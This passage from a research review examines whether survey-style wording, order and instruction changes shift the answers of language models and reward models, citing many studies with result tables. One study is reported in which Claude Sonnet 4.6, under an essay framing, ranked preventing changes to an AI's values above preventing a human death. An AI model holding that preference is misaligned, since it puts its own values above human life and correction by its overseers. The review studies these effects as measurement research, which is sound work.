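These results count against the idea that wording affects only people who have no real opinion. They do not prove that people construct their answers, because a person's feelings can be both strong and mixed, and the follow-up questions did not separate the two. Krosnick and Schuman concluded that different effects probably have different causes.

The forbid/allow effect may arise at the last step, when people choose between "yes" and "no". *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* reports experiments in which people brought similar attitudes to both questions but translated them into answers differently. Forbidding sounds more drastic than not allowing. Suppose disapproval of the speeches runs from 0 to 10, and people refuse to allow them at 5 or above but would forbid them only at 8 or above. Anyone from 5 up to 8 would answer "no" to both questions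 without changing their mind. If everyone answered like this, the 1983 percentages would imply that just under a fifth of Americans were in that range.

### When differences between groups survive

Experienced pollsters trust differences between groups more than the percentages themselves. If a wording adds ten points to both men's and women's support for a policy, the gap between them stays the same. Survey researchers use the term "form-resistant correlation" for the assumption that wording doesn't change such gaps. Using relative alignment relies on a similar assumption.

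The assumption often holds. Schuman and Presser found that filtering out people without an opinion barely changed the relation between opinions and background characteristics such as education. Kalton and Schuman also found little evidence that offering a middle option changes how answers relate to other variables.

In *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, Schuman and Presser (1977) found that the relation between education and opinion could change when they altered agree/disagree items, the tone of a word, or whether a question listed its answers. For example, when asked what they most wanted in a job, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from a list, but this difference disappeared when people answered in their own words.

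In the experiment on children's qualities, the answers mostly reflected one underlying contrast, between valuing self-direction and valuing conformity, and this contrast was the same in both orders. But the correlation between income and valuing conformity was −0.27 in the usual order and −0.46 in the reverse order, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Whether a group difference survives can also depend on how one measures it. The table below splits the answers to the oil question by how certain people were.

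| | "Used up" read first | "Used up" read last | Change in points | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very certain | 7.8% | 16.7% | 8.9 | × 2.4 |
| Not very certain | 28.7% | 47.0% | 18.3 | × 2.2 |

Order affected uncertain people twice as much as it affected the other group in percentage points, and the gap between the groups grew from 21 points to 30. But the effect on the odds (the share giving an answer divided by the share not giving it) was about the same for both groups.

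The softmax has the same property. Adding a constant to one option's reward multiplies that option's odds by the same factor on every item, but the change in its share depends on its starting share. Alignment scores use shares, so even a uniform bias in the rewards could move some items much more than others.

### How survey researchers use these results

Kalton and Schuman conclude that survey questioning is imprecise, but not that opinions are an illusion. The forbid/allow experiments show that wording can have a large effect on answers even when the attitude behind them has not changed. The percentage from a single form therefore cannot be treated as a fact about the public. Reporting that 37% of Americans opposed speeches against democracy in 1983, or that 19% did, would be misleading without giving the question.

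They advise measuring anything important with several items that differ in form, wording and context. A finding that appears in all of them is unlikely to be an artefact of one question. They also recommend comparing groups or surveys instead of relying on absolute levels, and checking that the question form affects each group similarly. Randomising the order of the options for each respondent stops an order effect from favouring the same option throughout a survey, but the effect still distorts individual answers.

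The same caution applies to the human side of an alignment score. With two options, the score for an item is one minus the gap between the model's share and the human share. Suppose a reward model put a share of 0.81 on permitting speeches against democracy. The same model would score 1.00 against the people who got the "forbid" question and 0.82 against those who got the "allow" question, even though the two groups would differ only in the question they heard.

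## Do survey answers from language models survive the same changes?

Since 2023, researchers have tried many of these experiments on language models. Developers build most reward models from language models, so a sensitivity to wording or layout may carry over. Christian and colleagues' comparison of Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models showed that at least some tendencies carry over.

Results from language models can't settle whether reward model measurements survive these changes, because scoring an answer is a different task from producing one. Polls of language models usually record which option letter the model gives or how probable each letter is, whereas a reward model scores the whole answer. A language model that tends to write "A" will not necessarily become a reward model that gives high scores to answers labelled A. Training on human choices can also weaken existing biases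 or add new ones. Tests of language models therefore suggest what to check in a reward model, but not how large any effect will be.

### Early tests

Santurkar and colleagues repeated their 2023 analysis with other prompt templates and with the answer options in a different order, and reported that their findings held. Those findings were mostly alignment scores averaged over many items, and an average can stay the same while individual answers change in opposite directions.

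Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, rewrote Pew questions to test whether language models' answers show five effects known from experiments with people: agreeing with a leading question, the forbid/allow effect, the response-order effect, and the effects of adding a "don't know" option or removing the middle one. As a control, they introduced three kinds of spelling error, which barely affect human readers. They drew 50 answers to each question from each of nine models. Six were versions of Meta's Llama 2, in three sizes, with and without the extra training, including human feedback, that turns a base model into a chatbot.

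No model matched the human pattern on all five effects, and every model's answers changed significantly in response to some of the spelling errors. The table shows average changes in percentage points for the Llama 2 models, and "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Llama 2 model | "Forbid" for "allow" | Options in reverse order | Scrambled letters in the "allow" questions |
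|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | −60 | 25 | −10 |
| 13B, base | −55 | 46 | −6 |
| 70B, base | −42 | 5 | 2 (n.s.) |
| 7B, chat | −7 (n.s.) | −10 | −25 |
| 13B, chat | −7 (n.s.) | −9 | −23 |
| 70B, chat | 4 (n.s.) | 0 (n.s.) | −16 |

In the "forbid" column, a positive number means that the model refused to allow things more often than it agreed to forbid them, as people do. The base models did the opposite by a wide margin. A model that said "yes" to everything would score −100, because it would never refuse to allow anything and would always agree to forbid it. "Yes" was also always option A, so the test can't separate a preference for the word from a preference for the position, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have found a pull towards the first option in other language models. (The paper's formula for the reverse-order column leaves unclear which option it counts, so the direction of those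 changes is uncertain.)

Some of the question pairs also changed more than the verb. In one pair, the first question was whether it was acceptable for advertisers to use facial recognition on people looking at public displays, and the second was whether to forbid companies from using it to track employees' attendance. Someone could consistently accept the first use and want to forbid the second.

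The chat models reacted less than the base models to new wording but more to misspellings. In 23 of the 29 cases where a spelling error significantly affected both versions of a model, the chat version changed more. Without the spelling control, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model in the same study, would have looked more stable than it was. A leading question moved its answers by 5.5 points, while scrambling the letters inside words moved them by 28.7 points.

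A good match with human opinion didn't mean that a model's answers were stable either. GPT-3.5 Turbo and a related model had almost identical scores for alignment with the US public, but the changes affected their answers very differently.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger and colleagues (2024) questioned the multiple-choice format. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. Most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the test's options. Models answered differently when the prompt did not force a choice, and when it did, their answers depended on how it forced the choice and how it was worded. Their open-ended replies also differed from their multiple-choice answers.

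A reward model cannot answer outside the forced choice. The nearest equivalent to an unforced answer would be to write full replies arguing for each option, score them, and check whether replies for the same option still score highest.

Moore and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They put about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to several large models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, and found the answers relatively consistent across paraphrases, related questions, four languages, and multiple-choice and open formats. The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

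### A language gap that paraphrasing removed

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, also uses the Political Compass as its main instrument. They gave the test to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times each. They sent each statement in a separate request, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. On the economic axis, lower numbers are further left.

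GPT-3.5 scored −5.651 in English and −3.526 in Spanish, a gap of 2.125 points. The gap was about twice its standard deviation across the four runs, and it stayed positive in 95% of random resamples of the statements. A reader could easily have concluded that GPT-3.5 was more right-wing in Spanish.

The researchers then paraphrased each questionnaire by machine-translating it into German and back. The table shows the Spanish score minus the English score on the economic axis, before and after paraphrasing.

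| Model | Official wording | Paraphrased wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.125 | −0.031 |
| GPT-4o | −0.062 | −1.906 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.094 | −1.031 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.000 | −1.469 |
| Mistral Large | −1.719 | −1.562 |

GPT-3.5's gap between Spanish and English scores disappeared, and three models that had shown almost no gap now had one. Much of this may come from changes in the English answers. Paraphrasing the English questionnaire moved four of the five models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, which would lower the Spanish-minus-English difference even if the Spanish answers didn't change. Some of the paraphrases may also have changed what a statement meant.

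Yet answers to individual statements seemed to change little. Across all five models, the correlation between answers to the official and paraphrased statements was 0.92 in English, 0.93 in Spanish and 0.94 in French. For GPT-3.5 alone it was lower, at 0.79 to 0.82.

A high correlation and a large shift can occur together because correlation doesn't change when all the answers shift by the same amount. If every answer moved half a step towards "agree", the correlation would still be 1. The economic score adds up only 18 statements, and five of them accounted for 57% of the Spanish–English differences under the official wording, so a few changed answers can move the total.

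The models' broad placement was more stable than their order. All five models landed left of centre on the economic axis in all three languages, but four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places when the language changed from English to Spanish or French. Some of those models had nearly equal scores in English. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example, were only 0.064 points apart on the social axis.

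A 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues, described by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, found much smaller language effects. The study used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in five European languages and found very few significant differences. It included only the six of 15 screened models that passed its robustness criteria, which may partly explain the smaller effects.

### Models that answer "no" either way

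Reversing a question can expose a model that simply prefers one answer word. Paraphrasing can't, because it usually leaves the direction of the question unchanged. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 16 language models whether it was wise to use a certain tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They then asked three reversed versions: whether using it would be unwise, whether the person should avoid it, and whether it was a mistake. These are practical judgements with a correct answer, not opinions, so a consistent model should change its "yes" to "no" when the question is reversed.

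Seven models kept the same stance under all three reversed wordings. Four others (three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B) mostly answered "no" to both the original and the reversed questions. They answered "yes" to 15–20% of the original questions and, with one exception, to 9–26% of the reversed ones. The remaining five gave mixed or unusable results.

The researchers separated caution from word preference with a simple calculation. Each situation has a score from −3 to 3 for how much the tool would improve things. A model's threshold is the score at which it endorses the tool half the time, so a high threshold means that the model is reluctant to act. If t is the model's real threshold and b is its preference for the word "no", then

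threshold with the original wording = t + b

threshold with the reversed wordings = t − b

because "no" means "don't act" in the original and "act" in the reversed versions. GLM-4-32B had a threshold of 2.56 with the original wording and an average of −4.28 with the reversed ones. Half their sum gives t = −0.86 and half their difference gives b = 3.42. With the original question alone, the model looks very cautious, but nearly all of that caution is a liking for "no". For Microsoft's phi-4, the thresholds were 1.45 and 2.93, which give t = 2.19 and b = −0.74, so its caution was real.

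Ordinary rewording would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers replaced "wise" with phrases such as "appropriate" or "the right tool", at least 15 of the 16 models still looked cautious with each wording.

Another model in the study, JEV, returns a probability instead of text. Its estimated b was −0.20, with an uncertainty of 0.24, so it showed no detectable word preference. Reward models also return numbers, but they can still favour "yes" or "no" because the researcher supplies those words as answers to be scored.

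### The order of options and questions

Rupprecht and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, to 18 language models in ten altered forms, and found that almost all the models favoured options near the end of the list. Other researchers have reported a bias towards the first option. A correction that assumes one direction could therefore make the bias worse in some models.

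The order of questions, as distinct from the order of response options, also changes people's answers in polls. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. Gore fell from 68% to 60% when he came second. The share of people who gave different answers about the two men barely changed, at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. This pattern, called the QQ equality, holds approximately across 72 datasets. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) tested it on a small Qwen model with 18 pairs of questions, keeping the first answer in the conversation while asking the second question. The equality failed for 13 pairs, but a more basic problem was that 17 pairs produced almost no spread of answers, with more than half the measured probabilities above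 99% for one option. Thirteen of the 18 pairs labeled their answers A and B, and swapping those labels changed the test result for four of them. Kang concluded that researchers should check that such probabilities vary enough before using them in place of a population's answers. Yang's method scores each item on its own, so question order can affect the scores only through added text, such as the question-and-answer steering prompts.

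### Changing the task around the question

In ordinary use, people rarely ask a model a survey question by itself. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to choose between pairs of countries on six traits, such as which has better "vibes" and which is more democratic. The models made each choice either with no added task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The researchers did not tell the models to adopt a different identity for any of these tasks.

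For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task produced a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests (37%), paraphrasing the question in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the randomness of the model's output in 8 of 150 (5%). Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual significance threshold. These percentages show how often a difference was significant, not how large it was, and the paraphrase test covered only one model. The analysis also left out about a fifth of the choices because the model did not pick the same country after the two swapped places, so the paraphrase result covers only choices that stayed the same when the order changed.

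In another experiment, the models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, ranging from receiving money to a nuclear war. Rankings of all 50 under different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, but on average 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. Under the school-essay task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions, compared with none when it had no added task.

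The condition with no added task was no more typical than the others. It was the second most unusual of the five in the outcomes experiment, and in the country experiment every model's preferences leaned further towards rich countries in this condition than they did on average. A reward model's scores for a bare survey question may therefore not match its scores for the same views in an essay or a news article.

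### Comparing noise with differences between models

Whether a shift matters depends on the conclusion that a researcher wants to draw. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared the instability of answers with the differences between models. They put ten questions from international values surveys to 12 models. Each question came with 30 versions of an introductory instruction, which varied in tone and in how it described the respondent. They also repeated one version ten times to measure random variation. For each model and question, they calculated

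noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across instructions) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. This happened in 49 of the 117 usable combinations, or 42%. Changing only the tone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, comparable to the distance between some countries.

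Adding the two spreads is a strict choice, because independent errors partly cancel. If the two spreads were 0.6 and 0.8 and the spread between models were 1.2, adding them would give a ratio of 1.17, while taking the square root of the sum of their squares would give 0.83. The ratio also depends on which other models are in the study, since similar models have little spread between them. For a reward model, the spread across repeats would be practically zero, leaving only the effect of the prompt.

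The answers were most unstable on whether abortion can be justified, with a median ratio of 1.38. The median for the question about homosexuality was much lower, at 0.57, partly because four models always answered 10, the most accepting option. But a low median does not mean that every model answers consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer to the homosexuality question under 25 of the other 29 instructions.

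Nguyen and Ahmad state that their ratio tests reliability, not validity. A low ratio shows that a model's average answer is stable enough to compare with other models' answers, but not that it reflects culture in the sense the survey's designers intended. One of the study's broad claims did survive: all ten models with enough answers to appear on the map fell in the half associated with self-expression, which includes most Western countries. Individual models' exact positions were much less reliable.

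### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains some of the disagreement. Moore and colleagues tested models with at least 34 billion parameters and found them fairly consistent. On the Political Compass, GPT-3.5 was less stable under paraphrase than the newer GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. But Tjuatja and colleagues found no steady trend across the three sizes of Llama 2, and GPT-4o was noisier than the smaller GPT-4o-mini in Nguyen and Ahmad's test. When Trhlik and colleagues changed the task, the smallest model they tested was the most stable and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least stable. A more capable model may be better at recognising both that two phrasings mean the same thing and that a Reddit post calls for something different from a school essay.

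How contested an item is has a more consistent effect. Moore and colleagues found the lowest consistency on controversial topics, and abortion was the noisiest question in the cultural study. In the country experiment, changing the task made a significant difference in 40% of tests on subjective traits and 31% of tests on factual ones such as life expectancy. This is a problem for opinion benchmarks because contested items best distinguish human groups.

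The studies disagree mainly because they compared different things. Suppose rewording moves each item's alignment score by about 0.1, up or down at random. The typical change in an average over n items is then 0.1/√n, which is 0.024 for 18 items but 0.0045 for the 493 Pew items that Yang used. A short political test can therefore give a different result after rewording, while an average over a long survey hardly changes. For the same reason, many individual answers may have changed in Santurkar and colleagues' study even though they found that their results held.

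The calculation assumes that the changes are random. A preference for "no", or for the last option in the list, pushes many items in the same direction, so it would not average out. Yang's averages could change little even if many individual items flip, and still be wrong if the reward models share such a preference.

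## Do reward scores change when the question is reworded?

Several studies have reworded prompts and measured how the reward scores changed. Some changes paraphrase the prompt, some reverse the question, and some describe the expected kind of response more clearly. A consistent reward model should give similar scores after a paraphrase and opposite scores after a reversal, so the tests have different criteria for a good result.

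### Paraphrase

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, define robustness as giving similar scores to inputs with the same meaning:

r(prompt, response) ≈ r(reworded prompt, reworded response)

The effect of rewording on reward scores is hard to test directly, because even a change that doesn't alter a response's meaning can make the response slightly worse. For example, putting quotation marks around a response keeps its meaning but makes its style worse. The researchers therefore mainly tested rankings. If a reward model scores one response above another, it should still do so after the same change is made to both.

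The researchers applied 28 kinds of change to items from RewardBench, where each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. For the paraphrase test, a Llama language model rewrote the prompt and both responses. For example, it changed the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" to "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", and the response "Dolphin and shark" to "Shark and dolphin".

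Wu and colleagues also trained two reward models on the same human ratings. One had standard training. The other had an extra penalty for scoring a response differently from its paraphrase, so that training minimised

(score − human rating)² + 10 × (score − score of the paraphrased response)²

averaged over the training data. The table shows how often each model originally preferred the better response, and how many percentage points it lost when the items were paraphrases.

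| Type of item | Standard: original accuracy | Standard: points lost | Trained for consistency: original accuracy | Trained for consistency: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 | 90.5% | 1.4 |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 6.6 | 66.4% | 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 | 78.9% | 3.9 |

The extra training reduced the drop in accuracy from rewording on ordinary chat and safety items but hardly changed it on harder chat. It also lowered accuracy on the original wording in all three categories. After rewording, the two models were almost level on ordinary chat, at about 89%, so most of the apparent gain there came from lower starting accuracy.

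Leading reward models lost more under paraphrase. InternLM2-20B lost 8 points and Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 16, with several others in between. Most of these models reacted more to paraphrase than to misspellings, whereas Tjuatja and colleagues had found the reverse in chat language models. The same Skywork model lost only 6 points when neighbouring letters were swapped in half the words. Skywork's larger Gemma-based model was an exception, losing 17 points to swapped letters and 15 to paraphrase.

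A fall in accuracy understates how many rankings changed, because some pairs go from wrong to right. If a is the share of pairs that go from right to wrong and b is the share that go from wrong to right, then

points lost = a − b

rankings changed = a + b

The standard model ranked about 15.4% of the safety pairs wrongly before rewording, so rewording can have corrected at most that share. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points, so between 11.8% and 42.6% of the rankings changed, assuming that the original accuracy in the table also holds for the paraphrased items alone. Opinion items have no better or worse answer, so the relevant figure for them is the flip rate, which is the share of rankings that change in either direction.

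Opinion items could also be easier to flip because they have no right answer. RewardBench pairs a good response with a flawed one, which should often produce a large lead in score. "Definitely happen" and "probably happen" are equally good replies to a poll question, so their scores may be close, and a small lead is easier to reverse. Suppose a paraphrase changes the lead by a random amount, normally distributed around zero. If the lead is twice the standard deviation of the change, the ranking reverses about 2% of the time. If it is half the standard deviation, the ranking reverses about 31% of the time.

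However, Wu and colleagues paraphrased the responses as well as the prompts, whereas a pollster can reword a question without changing the answer options. Some of the lost accuracy may come from paraphrasing the responses, since a paraphrase can fix a flaw in the worse response or add one to the better response. The researchers checked only a small sample by hand. Their consistency training also covered only the responses. They tried paraphrasing the prompts instead, but this worked less well.

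### Rewording only the prompt

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, changed only the prompt, though in a different field, robotics. They tested models that score a robot's progress towards a written goal from 1 to 5, using 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrased goals, about nine per recording. Three language models screened the paraphrases for changes of meaning. In a sample that people also checked, the screening caught 24 of the 25 paraphrases that at least one person had flagged.

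The researchers counted how often the same recording received a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a successful score (4 or 5) under another. For two models trained specifically to score robots, this happened with 3.4% of recordings when the paraphrases used synonyms, and with 8.6% and 11.4% when the paraphrases described the desired end state instead of the action, or the reverse. General-purpose models that accept images and text were much less consistent. Their scores changed this way on 5% to 61% of recordings, depending on the model and the type of paraphrase, and larger models weren't reliably more stable.

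These figures depend on the number of paraphrases, because each extra wording is another chance for a contradiction. A single paraphrase changed the specialised models' verdicts between 0.9% and 4.5% of the time.

The results suggest that a model is more stable on the task it was trained for. It is unclear whether this stability extends to reward models scoring opinion poll answers, because their specialised training teaches them to compare replies to chatbot users, and a bare "probably not happen" is an unusual reply.

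### Asking for the best and the worst

With reward models, asking for the best thing and then for the worst is like swapping *forbid* for *allow* in a survey.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* tested about 128,000 one-token answers for each Llama-based model and 256,000 for each Gemma-based one. The first question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers then replaced "greatest" with "best" and with "worst".

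Scores for "greatest" and "best" were highly correlated in all ten models. Scores for "worst" were not simply the reverse of those for "best". Many tokens scored badly on both, which is reasonable for fragments of computer code that answer neither question. A few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recently invented word for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own. A hedging poll option such as "neither good nor bad" might similarly score well whichever way the question was asked.

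The preference for common words also persisted when the question changed from "best" to "worst", so it does not reflect a view about those words. More frequent words scored significantly higher in all ten models under "best", in eight under "greatest" and in seven under "worst". After the researchers accounted for how positive or negative each word was, the counts were two, five and eight.

Reversing the question also changes the interpretation of a more disturbing result. The researchers searched for the short token strings that one Gemma-based model scored lowest. The word "Jews" appeared in such strings when the question was about the greatest thing, which alone could look like hostility, but it also appeared when the question was about the worst thing. The researchers suggest that training against harmful content may have taught reward models to penalise any mention of certain groups.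 That is still a serious bias, but it differs from a low opinion of the group. It could affect any poll item where only one option names a religious or ethnic group.

Asking both questions makes it possible to separate a judgement from a word preference, much as Dong and colleagues did for language models that favoured "no". For any two answers A and B, let j be the part of A's lead that comes from judging A to be better, and w the part that comes from preferring its wording. Then

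lead of A over B when the question asks for the best = w + j

lead of A over B when the question asks for the worst = w − j

Suppose that "freedom" leads "love" by 1.5 points as the best thing and by 0.9 points as the worst. Half the sum gives w = 1.2, and half the difference gives j = 0.3, so most of the lead under "best" is a preference for the word. The calculation is approximate because it assumes that w and j are the same size under both questions. The models tended to separate positive words more sharply when asked for the best thing, and five of the ten separated negative words more sharply when asked for the worst.

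### Which preferences reversed?

Christian and colleagues extended the test from three prompts to 54, half asking for something good and half for something bad. The prompts varied the adjective ("best", "greatest" or "most good", for example), the phrase after it ("ever", "of all time" or "in the world") and the request for a one-word answer. They scored lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme, and compared the median rank of each theme in Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models.

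The table shows which family of models ranked each theme higher. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success", and communion words concern relationships, such as "friends". The other five themes come from a dictionary of moral language.

| Theme | Ranked higher as a good thing by | Ranked higher as a bad thing by | Did the difference reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama-based models | Gemma-based models | Yes |
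| Communion | Gemma-based models | Llama-based models | Yes |
| Care | Gemma-based models | Llama-based models | Yes |
| Authority | Llama-based models | Llama-based models | No |
| Loyalty | Gemma-based models | Gemma-based models | No |
| Sanctity | Gemma-based models | Gemma-based models | No |
| Fairness | Llama-based models | No clear difference | Unclear |

Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did under both kinds of prompt. If they valued authority more, they should have been less inclined to name it as the worst thing. The simplest explanation is that Llama-based models give relatively high scores to these words as responses, whatever the question. In the notation above, this would mean that the two families differ more in w than in j. A researcher who used only the 27 positive prompts would have found a statistically significant difference in support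 for authority, and 26 of those prompts would have seemed to replicate it.

Alternatively, someone could sincerely name power as both the best and the worst thing in the world, and authority may be similar. This reading seems less plausible for loyalty and sanctity, because the lists contained only words for the virtuous side of each theme.

The agency and communion results are better evidence that the scores depend on the question. The differences between the families measured 0.40 to 0.43 on Cohen's d, a standard measure of the size of a difference. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen score from the family expected to rank higher would beat one from the other family about 61% of the time. Both families also had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens for positive prompts. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words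 and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

Comparing two families hides any word preference they share. If all ten models gave "love" an extra point under every prompt, the difference between the families would still reverse perfectly. A shared word preference could affect an alignment score, however, because that score compares a reward model with people instead of with another reward model.

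### Preferences from before reward training

Christian and colleagues then looked for the source of the stable differences. Llama and Gemma language models already showed the agency and communion pattern in their word probabilities, both before and after instruction tuning. The pattern also reversed under negative prompts, so the models responded to the polarity of the question before anyone turned them into reward models.

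The researchers also expressed the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. The formula given earlier for training a language model on rewards can be rearranged to find the reward that would turn one model into another:

reward = (1/β) × log(probability in the second model / probability in the first) + a constant for the prompt

Rare tokens can produce huge ratios that have no effect on what either model writes, so the researchers weighted each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. They did this for 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, using the "greatest thing ever" prompt. In every pair, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "freedom" than for "love". The gap generally grew with model size.

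In the reward models the researchers trained, the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based versions narrowed early in training on about 77,000 comparisons, then levelled off about a third of the way through without disappearing. In further runs with different amounts of data, about 100,000 comparisons largely removed the difference. A reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, still differed from both after that many comparisons. Two existing reward models, one Llama-based and one Gemma-based, differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

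This makes stable scores weaker evidence of human preferences. A preference that holds across all 54 prompts, and reverses when it should, may come from text that a language model was trained on years earlier. Researchers who find that a reward model agrees with a certain group can't conclude that the people who compared the training responses held that group's views.

### Changing the instructions

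Changing the task described in the prompt had the largest effects. Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored four of their datasets with a clearer instruction, and the results on moral judgement changed most.

The original prompt asked a fixed yes-or-no question, and the response described an action, which made it a strange reply. The new prompt asked for a description of a morally acceptable action, so the same text became a suitable reply. The table shows how often each reward model scored the acceptable action above a similar but unacceptable one.

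| Reward model | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 67.5% | 97.4% |
| Skywork-8B | 56.8% | 97.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 54.0% | 95.9% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 39.4% | 99.6% |

The models' ranking also changed. INF-ORM-70B went from last to first and InternLM2-7B from first to fourth, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.4. The new accuracies are so close together that their order means little. The original gaps were much larger, but the original ranking mostly reflected how well each model handled an odd prompt.

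The clearer instruction helped only slightly with the dataset's long Reddit posts about moral dilemmas. With the original prompt, a randomly chosen acceptable post outscored an unacceptable one 55% to 63% of the time, depending on the reward model. With the new prompt, the range was 58% to 66%.

The other changes were milder. On StereoSet, Ghazaryan and Dönmez first gave the reward models only the opening text, then added an instruction to continue it with one more sentence. Without the instruction, InternLM2-7B preferred the anti-stereotyped continuation to the stereotyped one in 59% of pairs. With it, the share fell to 45%, so the model's overall preference reversed.

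The instruction also reduced how often the same model preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotyped one, from 56% of pairs to 13%. In the main part of their paper, Ghazaryan and Dönmez interpret the original result as a trade-off in which the model gives up relevance to avoid stereotypes. The second test suggests a simpler explanation for this model, which is that without an instruction it may not have treated the task as continuing a text.

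Results for separate kinds of stereotype were more stable. Where there was already a clear bias on gender, profession or race, its direction was the same with or without the instruction. Most models were biased towards stereotypes about gender and profession but against those about race. Because the overall score combines these opposing biases, a moderate change in one can reverse the direction of the overall score.

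Individual decisions were less stable than the averages. For three of the five models, the overall preference for stereotyped or anti-stereotyped continuations moved by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. But across all five models, 13% to 23% of the decisions on individual pairs changed. In the three stable models, most of these changes must have cancelled out.

The researchers also used WinoGender, a set of sentences about people in various occupations that differ only in their pronouns. Adding "Complete the following sentence" changed between 9% and 32% of decisions. Skywork-8B scored the female version higher in 27% of pairs without the instruction and 39% with it, so it still favoured the male version, but less often. INF-ORM-70B went from a slight male preference to an equally slight female one, though the male preference in the original test was too small to distinguish from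 chance.

Some of these decisions would have changed without any rewording. Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored identical texts after changing only the batch size, the number of texts processed at once, and this changed 0.2% to 4.3% of decisions on StereoSet and 2% to 20% on WinoGender. Batch size can alter the rounding in the calculations, and when two responses are nearly tied, a rounding error can decide which one scores higher. A flip rate of 10% could therefore mean very little for a model with many near-ties, so a wording test needs a comparison with repeated scoring of the original wording.

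Each moral judgement pair had a correct choice, so the improvement in accuracy shows which prompt better measured what the models could distinguish. Opinion polls have no correct answers, so if two prompts gave opposite answers about gun control, we couldn't use accuracy to choose between them. Yang's listed prompt may help by making it clear that the response should be one of the options, but an option's position in the list may then affect its score.

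### Has anyone reworded a whole poll?

Across these studies, broad contrasts were more stable under rewording than precise results. The difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based models on agency and communion held across dozens of similar prompts and reversed when the question was reversed. The direction of bias for particular kinds of stereotype stayed the same under a new instruction. Decisions on single items, overall scores that combined opposing tendencies, and the ranking of reward models were less stable. Wu and colleagues found that the reward model with the highest original accuracy no longer ranked first after 18 of their 28 changes.

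Yang's ranking of human groups averages over many items but depends on small differences between groups. The paraphrase results can't show whether rewording the questions would change the ranking, because they concern pairs in which one response is better than the other.

Newer benchmarks also include reworded prompts, but for other purposes. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can recognise which style of response a prompt calls for. In one item, one prompt calls for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and another for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. The benchmark adds two paraphrases of each prompt to check whether a model's preferences stay consistent.

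*Poolwise* (2026) has a design closer to what a poll would need. It scores the same response under three rewordings of its original prompt and measures the average shift in score, both with and without regard to direction. Neither average would show how the distribution of answers to an opinion item changed. In the invented example about robots and jobs, the four answers had rewards of 1, 2, 1 and 0. If a new wording added two points to every answer, the average shift would be two points, but the opinion distribution would not change. If the new wording instead raised "definitely happen" by one point and lowered "probably happen" by one point, the average shift would be zero, or half a point ignoring direction. But the share for "definitely happen" would rise from 0.20 to 0.53, making it the top answer.

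Neither these studies nor Yang's format check reworded opinion poll items. No published study appears to have done so for reward models across a whole benchmark, although one may exist. The effect of ordinary rewording on a reward model's alignment scores and on the order of the human groups is therefore still unknown.

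## Do reward scores change when the response options are reordered?

Reordering the options changes only their positions in the list, so it can affect reward scores only when the prompt lists the options. In such a prompt, moving one option can change the scores of all of them. Machine-learning researchers call a preference for options in a particular position "position bias." Yang's format check shuffled the list for only one item, and the larger tests come from research outside opinion polling.

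### What an unlisted prompt loses

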